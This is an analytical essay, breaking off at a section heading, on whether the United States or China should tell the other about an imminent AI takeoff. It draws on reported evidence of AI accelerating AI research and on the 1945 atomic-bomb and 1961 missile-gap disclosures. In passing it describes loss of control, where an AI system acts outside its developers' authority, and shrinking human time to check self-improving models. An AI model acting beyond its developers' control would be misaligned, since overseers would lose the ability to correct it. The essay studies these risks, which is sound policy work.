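# Whether and how the United States and China should tell each other about an imminent AI breakthrough

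## The choice facing a government that discovers a takeoff at home

An intelligence explosion, or takeoff, is a period in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, so that capability rises much faster than before. The companies closest to one are American, Chinese companies are some months behind, and the two governments are nuclear-armed strategic rivals. A takeoff would probably begin inside a single company, and that company's government might know about it weeks or months before the public and the rival government did. The first government would then have to decide whether to tell its rival and, if so, when, how much, and through which channel.

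Disclosure here means that one government deliberately tells the other that a takeoff has begun or is near. Discovery means that the rival finds out on its own, through espionage, a leak or inference from public signs. Most writers on the subject treat the United States as the leader and China as the rival, but the argument is much the same with the roles reversed.

### How a takeoff could begin unseen

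Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the feedback loop behind a takeoff. A company gives its best model a large share of its coding and experiments, so the next, stronger model arrives sooner. That model takes on more of the work, and its successor arrives sooner again. Each round leaves people less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build another. The loop ends in full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement.

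A company can run this loop without selling the model or even mentioning it. The best-documented case is Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that assesses AI risk, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models behind the speed-up METR found were unreleased, and three of them had finished training between July and October. Someone who followed only public results would have had trouble noticing the speed-up. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone are consistent with one jump and an otherwise steady pace, and the faster trend appears once the internal models are included.

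Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* conceded in June that public benchmarks measure what models can do but cannot show how much those models speed up the development of new ones. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, says that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance. It adds that evidence on the subject comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases.

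A government has the same trouble as everyone else unless somebody inside talks to it. The likeliest informant is the company. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in the same week that policymakers find it hard to judge the pace from outside. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working in a company with an employee's access, could be a further source if they reported to the government. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes as Anthropic's chief executive that his company has begun working with some. He adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps to the whole industry. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term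 for AI in general and implies nothing about systems beyond human ability.)

Public stock-market filings are another source of evidence. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Beijing could read that sentence as soon as Washington could. The home government might not even be the first to learn. A foreign intelligence service with access to the company's network might see the evidence before any official at home asked for it.

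### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale used, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. "Leads" means AL4, where the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5. The company built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the industry has no standard method for such a count and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

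The 26% also measures work rather than progress. OpenAI says of its own data that as automation spreads, the tasks AI does worst take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. A takeoff depends on the pace of progress, and the evidence about that pace has changed quickly. Anthropic's policy, in Cotra's account, sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold.

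Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR published an estimate on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the figure was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it called that share very uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

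These numbers are uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and the baseline years may have been unusually slow. Staff estimated gains in their own productivity as high as twelvefold, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. Outsiders are also limited in what they can verify, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

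This is not yet a takeoff by the definition above. People still direct the research, the models mostly assist, and only the pace has clearly begun to change. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It also saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, though it was not confident about this. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She adds that a "naive" extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, reaches superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation relies on about a year of noisy data from one company, but a government could want a plan even if it doubts the result.

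### What a rival can see unaided

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the latest estimate of China's lag as about 6 to 7 months, and says it would be 13 to 14 if Chinese developers didn't benefit from following closely behind American ones. Amodei similarly wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). User votes suggest a narrower gap. On the Arena leaderboard, where people choose between the answers of two models, Anthropic had 1,503 points in March 2026 and Alibaba had 1,449, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Under the usual Elo formula, that 54-point lead means Anthropic's answer would win about 58 of every 100 votes against Alibaba's.

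A lag of a given number of months represents more progress during a takeoff than before it. If the leader moves at double the old pace, a seven-month lag equals fourteen months of progress at the old rate. Analysts who calculate the lag from released models also miss whatever the leader is holding back. And officials may not act on the measured gap. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year, yet people in Washington have kept talking about China "catching up".

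Chinese developers stay close to American ones partly because so much information is available to them. They read research papers and blog posts about promising techniques, and they train their own models on the outputs of stronger American ones (distillation). ChinaTalk also lists espionage, which may yield research secrets or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and gossip at San Francisco parties. Company statements are another source, such as OpenAI's report that its number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. An analyst in Beijing could learn from METR's report and the press coverage of it the approximate pace of progress at Anthropic, the probable cause of that pace, and the months in which three secret models finished training.

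Data centres and hiring are visible too, but they would have been poor guides in this case, because an observer would have seen only a large company growing. Training compute grew no faster than before. According to Rodriguez's summary of METR's findings, a burst of hiring might have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted.

If the US government kept a takeoff secret, China might still learn much about it through espionage. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney doubts that American security is good enough to stop China from tracking technical developments inside US projects, and he expects a takeoff lasting months or years to leave China time to notice. But he also notes that many influential people in China are sceptical that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, and that a sudden algorithmic jump could catch them off guard. Even if China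 understood the technology accurately, it would have to guess how the balance of power would change.

### The four options

The leading government has four options, which differ in how much it tells the rival and whether it asks for anything in return.

1. Say nothing, and hope that the rival finds out late or not at all.
2. Give a limited warning, for instance that AI research at home has sped up sharply, with no figures and no company's name.
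3. Disclose in full: how fast capability is rising, what the systems can do, which safeguards are in place and what the government intends to do with its lead. This need not include the weights or the training methods.
4. Disclose, and propose limits that would bind both sides.

Anthropic sketched the last course in June 2026, when it called for a mechanism by which frontier developers in several countries could slow down or pause and verify that the others had done the same. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company argued that a pause by one company alone would only change who leads. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei has since asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may work on its successors. A government with such a rule at home could offer it abroad. Delaney thinks the offer might succeed, since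 a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on itself in exchange for an American slowdown.

Timing affects each of these choices. A message sent early, while the evidence is as ambiguous as METR's, may turn out to be a false alarm. If the government waits, the rival will learn from the message that it is already far behind. Either message could go through the channel for reporting AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026.

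### The two dangers

A rival that learns of a takeoff may be frightened enough to attack. In Delaney's account, the attack could range from cyberattacks on training runs to missile strikes on data centres and worse. The rival may instead race, putting everything it has into its own takeoff and dropping the safeguards that slow it down. This would raise the chance of a loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its developers' authority and they cannot readily stop it.

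Strategists distinguish preventive attacks, which aim to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, from preemptive attacks, which are launched in the belief that the other side is about to strike. Bombing a data centre to halt a takeoff would be preventive, although much writing on AI calls it preemptive. The distinction affects what a message to the rival has to achieve. A government can calm the fear of an imminent strike by showing that its forces are at rest, but this would not reassure a rival that is worried about its position two years from now.

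Whether the rival is more likely to attack or to race probably depends on whether it thinks it can keep up. If it thinks it can, by stealing model weights or quickly copying the leader's advances, racing looks better than war. If it thinks it has too few chips to keep up, attacking becomes more appealing. A message that stresses how large the lead is therefore makes an attack more likely, while one that stresses how small it is makes a race more likely.

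Experts disagree about whether openness would help. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025), Sarah Kreps sees the main danger as a long period of uncertainty about what the other side has, and she suggests that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage responds that speed is itself dangerous because competitors already cut corners on safety and security. Disclosure would remove a cause of war in Kreps's view, but Brundage's argument implies that it could do harm if it led the rival to speed up.

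Silence avoids neither danger, because the rival may discover the takeoff anyway. It would then have alarming news without the leading country's explanation, and the concealment would look like evidence of bad intent. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, whatever its real state. A rival could therefore attack over an imagined takeoff, and a government with a policy of silence would struggle to correct the mistake.

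There is still a case for silence. China might not discover the takeoff on its own, whereas disclosure would ensure that it knows. If Delaney's sceptics in Beijing are as influential as he suggests, a warning from Washington might be what changes their minds. It would also show Chinese researchers that the approach works, which would be some help in catching up even if the warning left out every detail.

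### Receiving a message and believing it

A secure line can guarantee that a message arrives, but not that the recipient believes it. A government that discloses a takeoff has to convince its rival both that the takeoff is real and that it will not use its lead to dominate.

The promise is the harder part, because of what political scientists call a commitment problem. A state that is about to become stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, since nothing will force it to keep its word. Delaney finds it difficult to imagine anything the United States could say or do in advance that would bind it once it had a decisive advantage. His closest suggestion is to write into the models' specifications that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any new AI that lacks the same rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a constraint, and even if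 it did, Beijing would need a way to check that the models had the rule.

The claim that a takeoff is under way looks easier to prove, but Beijing might still suspect a bluff meant to extract concessions, or company hype that officials had taken at face value. Figures and test results would address that suspicion, though some of them would also help Chinese developers catch up. Anthropic faced a smaller version of this problem with METR's report. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked showing others how to go faster, and he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A government writing to a rival would face the same trade-off, and the rival would be far less inclined to take its word.

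## 1945: how the United States told the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb

In 1944 and 1945 the American government was secretly building the atomic bomb with British help, and it had to decide whether to tell the Soviet Union, an ally that might soon become a rival. Several of its advisers wanted to tell Stalin early and make him an offer at the same time. Harry Truman, who became president in April 1945, waited until 24 July, eight days after the first test and thirteen days before the bombing of Hiroshima. He then made a brief remark at the Potsdam conference that told Stalin very little.

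### Bohr's argument for an early approach

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the bomb project when he reached England. He had friends among Soviet physicists. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, recalled in The New York Review of Books in 1964 that Bohr was certain that, as things stood, the alliance with Moscow would not outlast the war. Bohr expected an arms race to follow, and he wanted Roosevelt to talk to Stalin before the bomb was built.

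Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) reprints long passages of the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt on 3 July 1944. He warned Roosevelt that any temporary advantage, "however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". He argued that to prevent a secret competition, every country would have to open its industry and military preparations to the others, and that no country would do so without a guarantee of its own security in return. He also thought that a government could find out whether another was sincere only by negotiating with it over what each would give up.

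In a second memorandum, of 24 March 1945, he added that the offer had to come while it could still pass for friendly advice. If the United States waited until its preparations were far advanced, the approach would look like "an attempt at coercion in which no great nation can be expected to acquiesce".

None of this required handing over the design of the bomb. Bohr suggested that the first conversation need only raise the hypothetical question of what each government would do if the physics that everyone knew in outline led to something that called for exceptional measures. Scientists who had known one another before the war could help prepare for that conversation. Bohr also doubted that the work was still secret. In a letter to Roosevelt dated 7 September 1944, he wrote that any leaked news of American success, however scanty, had probably made other countries work harder. A Soviet physics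 journal printed the letter in *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985).

### The refusal at Hyde Park

Churchill met Bohr on 16 May 1944 but bickered with his own scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr hardly got to speak. *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), written six days later, warned of the competition that nuclear weapons could bring. Oppenheimer knew of no reply. Roosevelt was friendlier. He listened to Bohr at length on 26 August and promised to raise the matter with Churchill.

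Less than four weeks later the two leaders turned him down. They met at Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park, New York, and initialled an aide-mémoire, a short note of what they had agreed. Roosevelt and Churchill (1944), in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" about tube alloys, the British code name for the project. They wanted the utmost secrecy to continue and thought they might use the bomb against Japan after careful consideration. In a third point, they called for enquiries into Bohr's activities and for steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". The State Department's edition, *Aide-Mémoire of Conversation Between the President and the Prime Minister*, has a row of dots in place of that point.

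Oppenheimer explained that Bohr wanted a private conversation between Roosevelt and Stalin, or between people who could speak for them, and a public announcement only after they had reached some understanding. Bohr had never proposed telling the world first, and other officials misunderstood him too. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944), a record of a White House meeting a few days after Hyde Park, shows that Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, had almost the opposite idea of Bohr's plan. He believed that Bohr wanted to threaten Germany with the bomb and then let Britain and America use it to keep the peace.

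A correct reading might have made no difference, because Roosevelt and Churchill wanted to keep the bomb between themselves. At the same meeting Roosevelt spoke in favour of a complete exchange of atomic information with Britain after the war. Bush privately feared that such a close partnership would spoil relations with Russia, but he could not say so with Cherwell in the room. On 30 September 1944, after Roosevelt had already decided against openness, Bush and James Conant, his colleague on the project, gave their own view to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. According to Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005), they wrote that secrecy had limits and that only international exchange of information and inspection could hold off an arms race. Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* records a similar conversation, in which the secretary agreed that the government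 ought to explore an international agreement.

### The advice Truman received

The following spring, Stimson saw the bomb as leverage. In May 1945 he compared the American position to a "royal straight flush" and hoped the bomb would be the "master card" in diplomacy. On 6 June he and Truman agreed to tell the Soviets about it only after a successful test. They also agreed that any nuclear partnership would depend on Soviet concessions over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria.

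Historians argue about how far this thinking went. Gar Alperovitz sees evidence of "atomic diplomacy" in a diary entry saying that Truman wanted to put off meeting Stalin until after the test. Burr notes that Robert Maddox and Gabriel Kolko deny any link between the date of the conference and a plan to intimidate Moscow. But the official history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, says that American officials scheduled the opening to coincide with the expected test. Whatever Truman's motive, a government that hopes to bargain with a new capability has an incentive not to mention it until it works. Bohr had warned that by then the approach would look like coercion.

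The Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on atomic policy, first recommended secrecy. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that Stimson passed this advice to Truman on 6 June, and that the committee thought the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in the plants needed to make bombs.

Six days later a committee of Chicago scientists under the physicist James Franck took a different position. The Franck Report argued mainly against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island. The scientists expected the arms race to begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" that nuclear weapons existed. They saw international control as the only alternative to the race, and thought a country that had first used the bomb in a surprise attack would find it hard to persuade others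 to accept such control.

The Science Panel (1945), on which Oppenheimer sat, disagreed with Franck's committee about a demonstration and favoured using the bomb on Japan. But on 16 June it too recommended warning allies. Before using the weapon, the United States should tell Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, that it had made considerable progress and might soon have bombs ready, and should invite suggestions about how they might all cooperate. On 21 June the Interim Committee changed its advice and recommended that Truman tell Stalin at Potsdam, because the United States would need Soviet confidence first if it wanted Soviet cooperation on atomic energy after the war.

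By 4 July, Stimson had planned what Truman could tell Stalin, according to the minutes of the Combined Policy Committee (1945), the Anglo-American body that oversaw the project. Stimson thought Truman should watch the atmosphere at the Potsdam conference. If Stalin was frank about other matters, Truman could say that the Americans were working on atomic fission for war, had made good progress, and would soon try to use a weapon, though it might not work. If it did work, the allies would need to discuss how to handle it in the interests of world peace. If Stalin pressed for details, Truman could decline to give them for the moment.

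Stimson then went to Potsdam and had second thoughts. In a paper he gave Truman on 21 July, he doubted that the United States could safely share its discovery until Russia put its promised constitution into effect, and he advised going slowly on any disclosure if that was a necessary condition. When Truman approached Stalin three days later, he had a committee's recommendation to tell Stalin about the bomb and more recent advice from his secretary of war to be careful.

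### The remark of 24 July

Nobody has found an official record of Truman's conversation with Stalin. The State Department's *Editor’s Note* gives four later accounts. Truman wrote that he "casually mentioned" to Stalin "a new weapon of unusual destructive force". James Byrnes, his secretary of state, recalled Truman reporting that he had also told Stalin of a plan to use it very soon unless Japan surrendered. Admiral Leahy, the president's chief of staff, remembered only a reference to a weapon more powerful than any yet seen in war. Churchill, who was watching from about five yards away, thought Stalin looked delighted. When Churchill asked how it had gone, Truman answered that Stalin had never asked a question.

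Even in Byrnes's version, which is the fullest, Truman left out most of Stimson's script. He did not say that the weapon was atomic, and he proposed no talks about controlling it. He also withheld the results of the test, although his diary for the next day (reproduced by DocsTeach) shows that he knew them in detail and had a date in mind for using the bomb. Oppenheimer adds that Truman left his interpreter behind to keep things casual, and called the result "carrying casualness rather far". He thought the president's advisers had agreed to some kind of remark because it would spare them the worst accusations of double-dealing.

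In most accounts, Stalin replied that he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would use it well against Japan. Truman took this to mean that Stalin did not know about the bomb. On the back of a photograph of the conference, now in the Truman Library, he wrote that Stalin "didn't realize what I was talking about!"

### What Stalin already knew

Truman was almost certainly wrong. Soviet spies in Britain and the United States had been reporting on the project for years. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, worked at Los Alamos and had described the plutonium bomb to his Soviet contact the month before. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, told the writer Felix Chuev decades later that Truman never used the words "atomic bomb" but that he and Stalin guessed his meaning at once. Burr adds, however, that the Soviets may not have known the specific plans for using the bomb. If Byrnes's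 version is right, then, Stalin learned something new about timing from the remark.

Stimson wrote in his diary on 31 December 1944 that he had told Roosevelt the Russians were spying on the project, but he believed they had not yet learned anything important. He advised against confiding in them until the United States could get something real in exchange. Stalin's blank face later seemed to confirm the Americans' assumption that the spies had not found much.

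A government that discovers a takeoff at home could easily make the same mistake, given how exposed AI developers are to espionage. It would be safer to draft any message as if the rival already had some of the information. Technical news is then the least useful part of the message, because a spy may have already reported it. The rival still lacks an authoritative statement of what the leading country intends to do and what it is willing to agree to, and Truman offered neither. Stalin also learned something from the concealment itself. He knew that his allies had built the bomb without telling him, and Truman's remark showed him that they still preferred not to explain.

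### The remark, Hiroshima and the Soviet programme

Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who was with Stalin at Potsdam, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin told Molotov about the conversation, and Molotov said that the Americans were raising their price. Stalin laughed and said that they would have to talk to Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, about speeding up the work. Zhukov published this more than twenty years later, under Soviet censorship, and both he and Molotov had reason to show that Truman had not impressed anyone. The story is still plausible, because Kurchatov's programme had existed since 1943 and Stalin only had to speed it up.

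Stalin made the major decision on 20 August, when he created a Special Committee under Lavrenty Beria, his security chief, to direct all the atomic work. Beria could draw on labour, materials and intelligence from across the Soviet state. Soviet scientists tested their first bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949, four years and nine days later. Four years was the shortest time Stimson had thought possible, and it fell within the American committee's estimate of three to ten years.

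Hiroshima was bombed only thirteen days after Truman's remark, so the dates alone are not enough to establish which of the two prompted Stalin to act. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is the standard Western history, thinks it was mainly Hiroshima. In his account, the Soviet programme was still small in the spring of 1945, its leaders' requests for faster progress got little response, and Stalin grasped the bomb's political importance only after it was used. Zhukov's story suggests that the remark at Potsdam prompted him, but it shows at most that Stalin decided to talk to Kurchatov, which falls short of reorganising an industry.

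On 8 August Stalin discussed the bomb with Averell Harriman, the American ambassador, and told him that the Soviet Union had its own atomic programme, which Stalin had not disclosed to the Americans at Potsdam two weeks earlier. According to Burr, the historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa finds this conversation "startling" and reads it as proof that Stalin took the bomb seriously.

The date of the Soviet Union's entry into the war with Japan is weaker evidence. American Heritage notes that Stalin told Truman on 17 July that he would attack on 15 August, but declared war on 8 August, and it attributes the change to Hiroshima. But 8 August was also exactly three months after the German surrender, the deadline Stalin had promised earlier, so he may have been keeping his word rather than hurrying because of the bomb.

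If Holloway is right, the remark did little to speed up the Soviet bomb, and silence at Potsdam would not have slowed it down, because Stalin learned from Hiroshima everything the remark had left out. The more likely harm was to Soviet trust in the United States. On 7 August Molotov commented to Harriman on how secretive the Americans had been about the project. Burr is skeptical of this comment, given what Soviet spies had reported, but Molotov could have known about the bomb and still resented the secrecy.

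### Stimson's proposal of September 1945

After Hiroshima, Stimson changed his mind again and, in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945), dropped the condition he had set at Potsdam. He still wanted Russia to become freer, but he now believed that demanding internal change would cause enough resentment to make that change less likely.

Stimson thought it was riskier to keep negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" than to approach Moscow at once. An immediate approach would gamble on Soviet good faith and might let the Soviets get the bomb a little sooner. But he expected the existing course to increase Soviet suspicion and drive an all-out effort to catch up. He cared less about whether Russia took four years or twenty to build a bomb than about whether it would be a willing partner when it succeeded.

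He proposed that the United States stop making and improving bombs if Britain and Russia agreed to do the same, and impound its existing bombs if all three governments promised never to use one without the others' consent. They would also share civilian uses of atomic energy. He cared most that the proposal come directly from Washington with British backing, because he thought the Soviets would not take an offer from a large group of nations seriously. He also thought it should not follow a series of threats.

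Truman's cabinet discussed the plan on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. According to OSTI, the discussion was mostly about sharing information on the bomb, although the core of the plan was the direct approach. James Forrestal, the navy secretary, called the bomb "the property of the American people". In polls that month, about 70% of the public and over 90% of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets with other nations. Patterson backed Stimson in full in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, but Truman never committed himself.

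This was the second time officials had mistaken an offer to negotiate for an offer to give the technology away. At Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill had rejected a public announcement that Bohr did not want. The cabinet then debated whether to release secrets, although Stimson had proposed a freeze. A president who wanted to tell Beijing about a takeoff would probably meet the same confusion, and would have to explain early and repeatedly that a warning need not include the model's weights.

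The Truman administration then took roughly the course that Stimson had advised against. It agreed on a position with Britain and Canada, and Byrnes went to Moscow to ask for Soviet support for a United Nations commission. Oppenheimer remembered that Byrnes was "touchingly afraid" the Soviets would ask him how to make a bomb, and that they were much less eager than Byrnes to discuss the subject. The United States presented its plan for international control to the United Nations in 1946, but the plan never took effect.

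### Would earlier disclosure have prevented the arms race?

The argument that telling the Soviet Union earlier would have made a difference rests on timing. In the summer of 1944 the two countries were allies, the United States had no bomb, and the Soviet Union had only a small research effort, so neither would have had to give up much. Stalin would have heard of the project from Roosevelt as well as from his spies, and an offer before the first test could not have looked like a threat. In talks, each side would at least have learned what the other would accept. By September 1945 the United States had destroyed two cities, and any proposal it made, however generous, came from the only country that had the weapon.

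The main argument against Bohr's plan is that Stalin would not have accepted it. The plan required every country to open its major industrial plants to inspection, and Stalin ran a closed police state. Oppenheimer admired Bohr and regretted that nobody had tried his plan, but he wrote that nothing he knew of Stalin gave "any shred of hope on that score". The Soviet programme had also begun in 1943, while the two countries were allies, so American secrecy at Potsdam did not start it.

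A later episode suggests how Moscow might have responded to Bohr's openness. In November 1945 Stalin received a report, now published by the Wilson Center, that the security service had sent agents to Denmark to get information on the bomb from Bohr. The agents pretended to be looking for equipment the Germans had looted. Their superiors had chosen Bohr because he was known to favour the free exchange of science.

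There was also a commitment problem, because American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb even if the president had accepted Stimson's terms. If the agreement had collapsed, the United States would have been producing bombs again long before the Soviet Union could make its first. Stalin would therefore have had good reason to want his own bomb before agreeing to a treaty.

Oppenheimer (1948), in *International Control of Atomic Energy*, called Soviet non-cooperation an essential part of the explanation for the failure of international control, but he did not think it was the whole explanation. That seems fair. The evidence about Stalin makes it unlikely that any message in 1944 would have stopped him from building the bomb. More plausibly, an early approach would have spared the Americans the charge of double-dealing and shown them, a year or two sooner, what Stalin would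 refuse. It would also have given away less than Roosevelt and Truman supposed, because so much of what they were protecting had already reached Moscow.

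## 1961: telling a rival that it is behind

On 21 October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defense, publicly told the Soviet Union that it was far behind in nuclear forces. Unlike Truman's remark at Potsdam, which told Stalin almost nothing, Gilpatric's speech gave figures. Satellite photographs had already shown that the Soviet lead in long-range missiles that Americans had feared did not exist. A year later Soviet missiles were in Cuba, and some people have blamed the speech. Theorists who study technology races have used the same missile race to work out when learning its position makes a competitor more reckless.

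### The missile gap

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets were opening a "missile gap". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In February 1959 he claimed that mass production of ICBMs was under way.

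Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, blame the mistake on Soviet secrecy and boasting, thin intelligence, and self-interest in Washington. The armed services supplied the estimates of Soviet forces, and the Air Force, which had the most to gain from a large threat, gave the highest. In 1960, the Air Force forecast that the Soviets would have 200 missiles by mid-1961, while the CIA forecast 150 and the Army and Navy 50, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won the presidency.

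All three forecasts were far too high. By 1961 the Soviet Union had four ICBMs and the United States had forty (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, 2023).

### What the photographs changed

American U-2 spy planes had photographed the Soviet test ranges but not most of the areas where missiles might be deployed. In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights together. Bird and Bird explain that even this did not settle the matter at once, because the analysts had to show that missiles were absent, and finding none in one region was no evidence about the next. Over the following year they checked the suspected sites and found that many had no missiles or were barely under construction. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported in the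 spring of 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing.

In June the official estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet ICBM launchers. A memorandum in the State Department's published records shows that opinions within the intelligence agencies ranged from "a few" to 125. In September the agencies cut the figure to 10 to 25, in an estimate reprinted as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They thought the Soviets had found their first ICBM too cumbersome to deploy widely and were waiting for its successor. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. The agencies also counted 250 to 300 Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not the United States from Soviet soil.

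### What Gilpatric disclosed, and why

Gilpatric told the broadcaster WGBH that he and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had concluded by February or March 1961 that the gap was in America's favour. McNamara told reporters this at an informal meeting, which embarrassed the White House. If Gilpatric remembered the date correctly, the two men reached that conclusion well before their own intelligence agencies did.

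By October the administration was ready to say it formally. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long extracts from Gilpatric's speech to a group of business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. He said that the United States had 600 heavy bombers, many more medium bombers that could reach the Soviet Union, and tens of thousands of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons. Even after a surprise attack, he said, it could strike back with a force "at least as extensive as what the Soviets can deliver by striking first". He gave no count of Soviet missiles and did not mention satellites. He came closest when he said that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Washington had to take Kremlin boasts at face value, a remark quoted in Realtime1960s' *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed*.

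Khrushchev was then pressing the Western powers over Berlin, where the East Germans had put up the wall in August. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, Gilpatric said the speech was meant to convince the Soviets that the United States would meet any threat to Berlin, and to persuade the NATO allies to build up their conventional forces. Kennedy read it in advance, his national security adviser wrote parts of it, and the secretary of state made changes. Gilpatric also said that after the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba that April, the administration did not want Khrushchev to think it felt weak.

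Khrushchev already knew how many missiles he had. He learned from Gilpatric's speech that the Americans now knew too, so his bluff would no longer work. Gilpatric made him no offer, and said that the United States was speeding up its Polaris submarine program and expanding production of the Minuteman, its new ICBM, so the Soviets could expect to fall further behind.

### Did the speech lead to the missiles in Cuba?

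Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba in May 1962, seven months after the speech. The argument for a link is that as long as Washington believed in the missile gap, he could get much of the benefit of a large ICBM force without paying for one. Once the bluff had failed, he needed real missiles that could reach the United States. His new ICBM was not ready, but he had plenty of medium-range missiles that could hit American cities from Cuba. Ellsberg worked on the speech as an analyst, and in *The Roswell Gilpatric Speech, 1961* (2022), an extract from his memoir, he accepts some of the blame for "greasing the skids" toward the crisis.

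There are good reasons not to make too much of this. The Soviet Union was behind whether or not Gilpatric said so, and Khrushchev could read in the newspapers how many missiles the Americans were putting into service. He also had other motives. In his memoirs he gave the defence of Cuba against another American invasion as his main reason, and added that Soviet missiles there would have evened the balance of power. The memoirs are self-serving, but his fear of an invasion was reasonable after the Bay of Pigs. He also resented the American missiles in Turkey, which could reach Soviet cities.

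Gilpatric's own view of the Cuban missiles is less useful, because it shows how one American judged them and is little evidence of why Khrushchev sent them. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Gilpatric called the missiles an important tactical step that complicated matters in NATO and Berlin, and said he had not seen them as a major strategic move.

Gilpatric's speech was probably one of several pressures on Khrushchev, and some of that pressure came from its being public. The Soviet Communist Party was holding its congress in Moscow that week, so the speech exposed Khrushchev's bluff in front of his own party and allies. A private message could have conveyed the same facts without humiliating him, but it would have done less to reassure NATO.

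### A race in which recklessness helps

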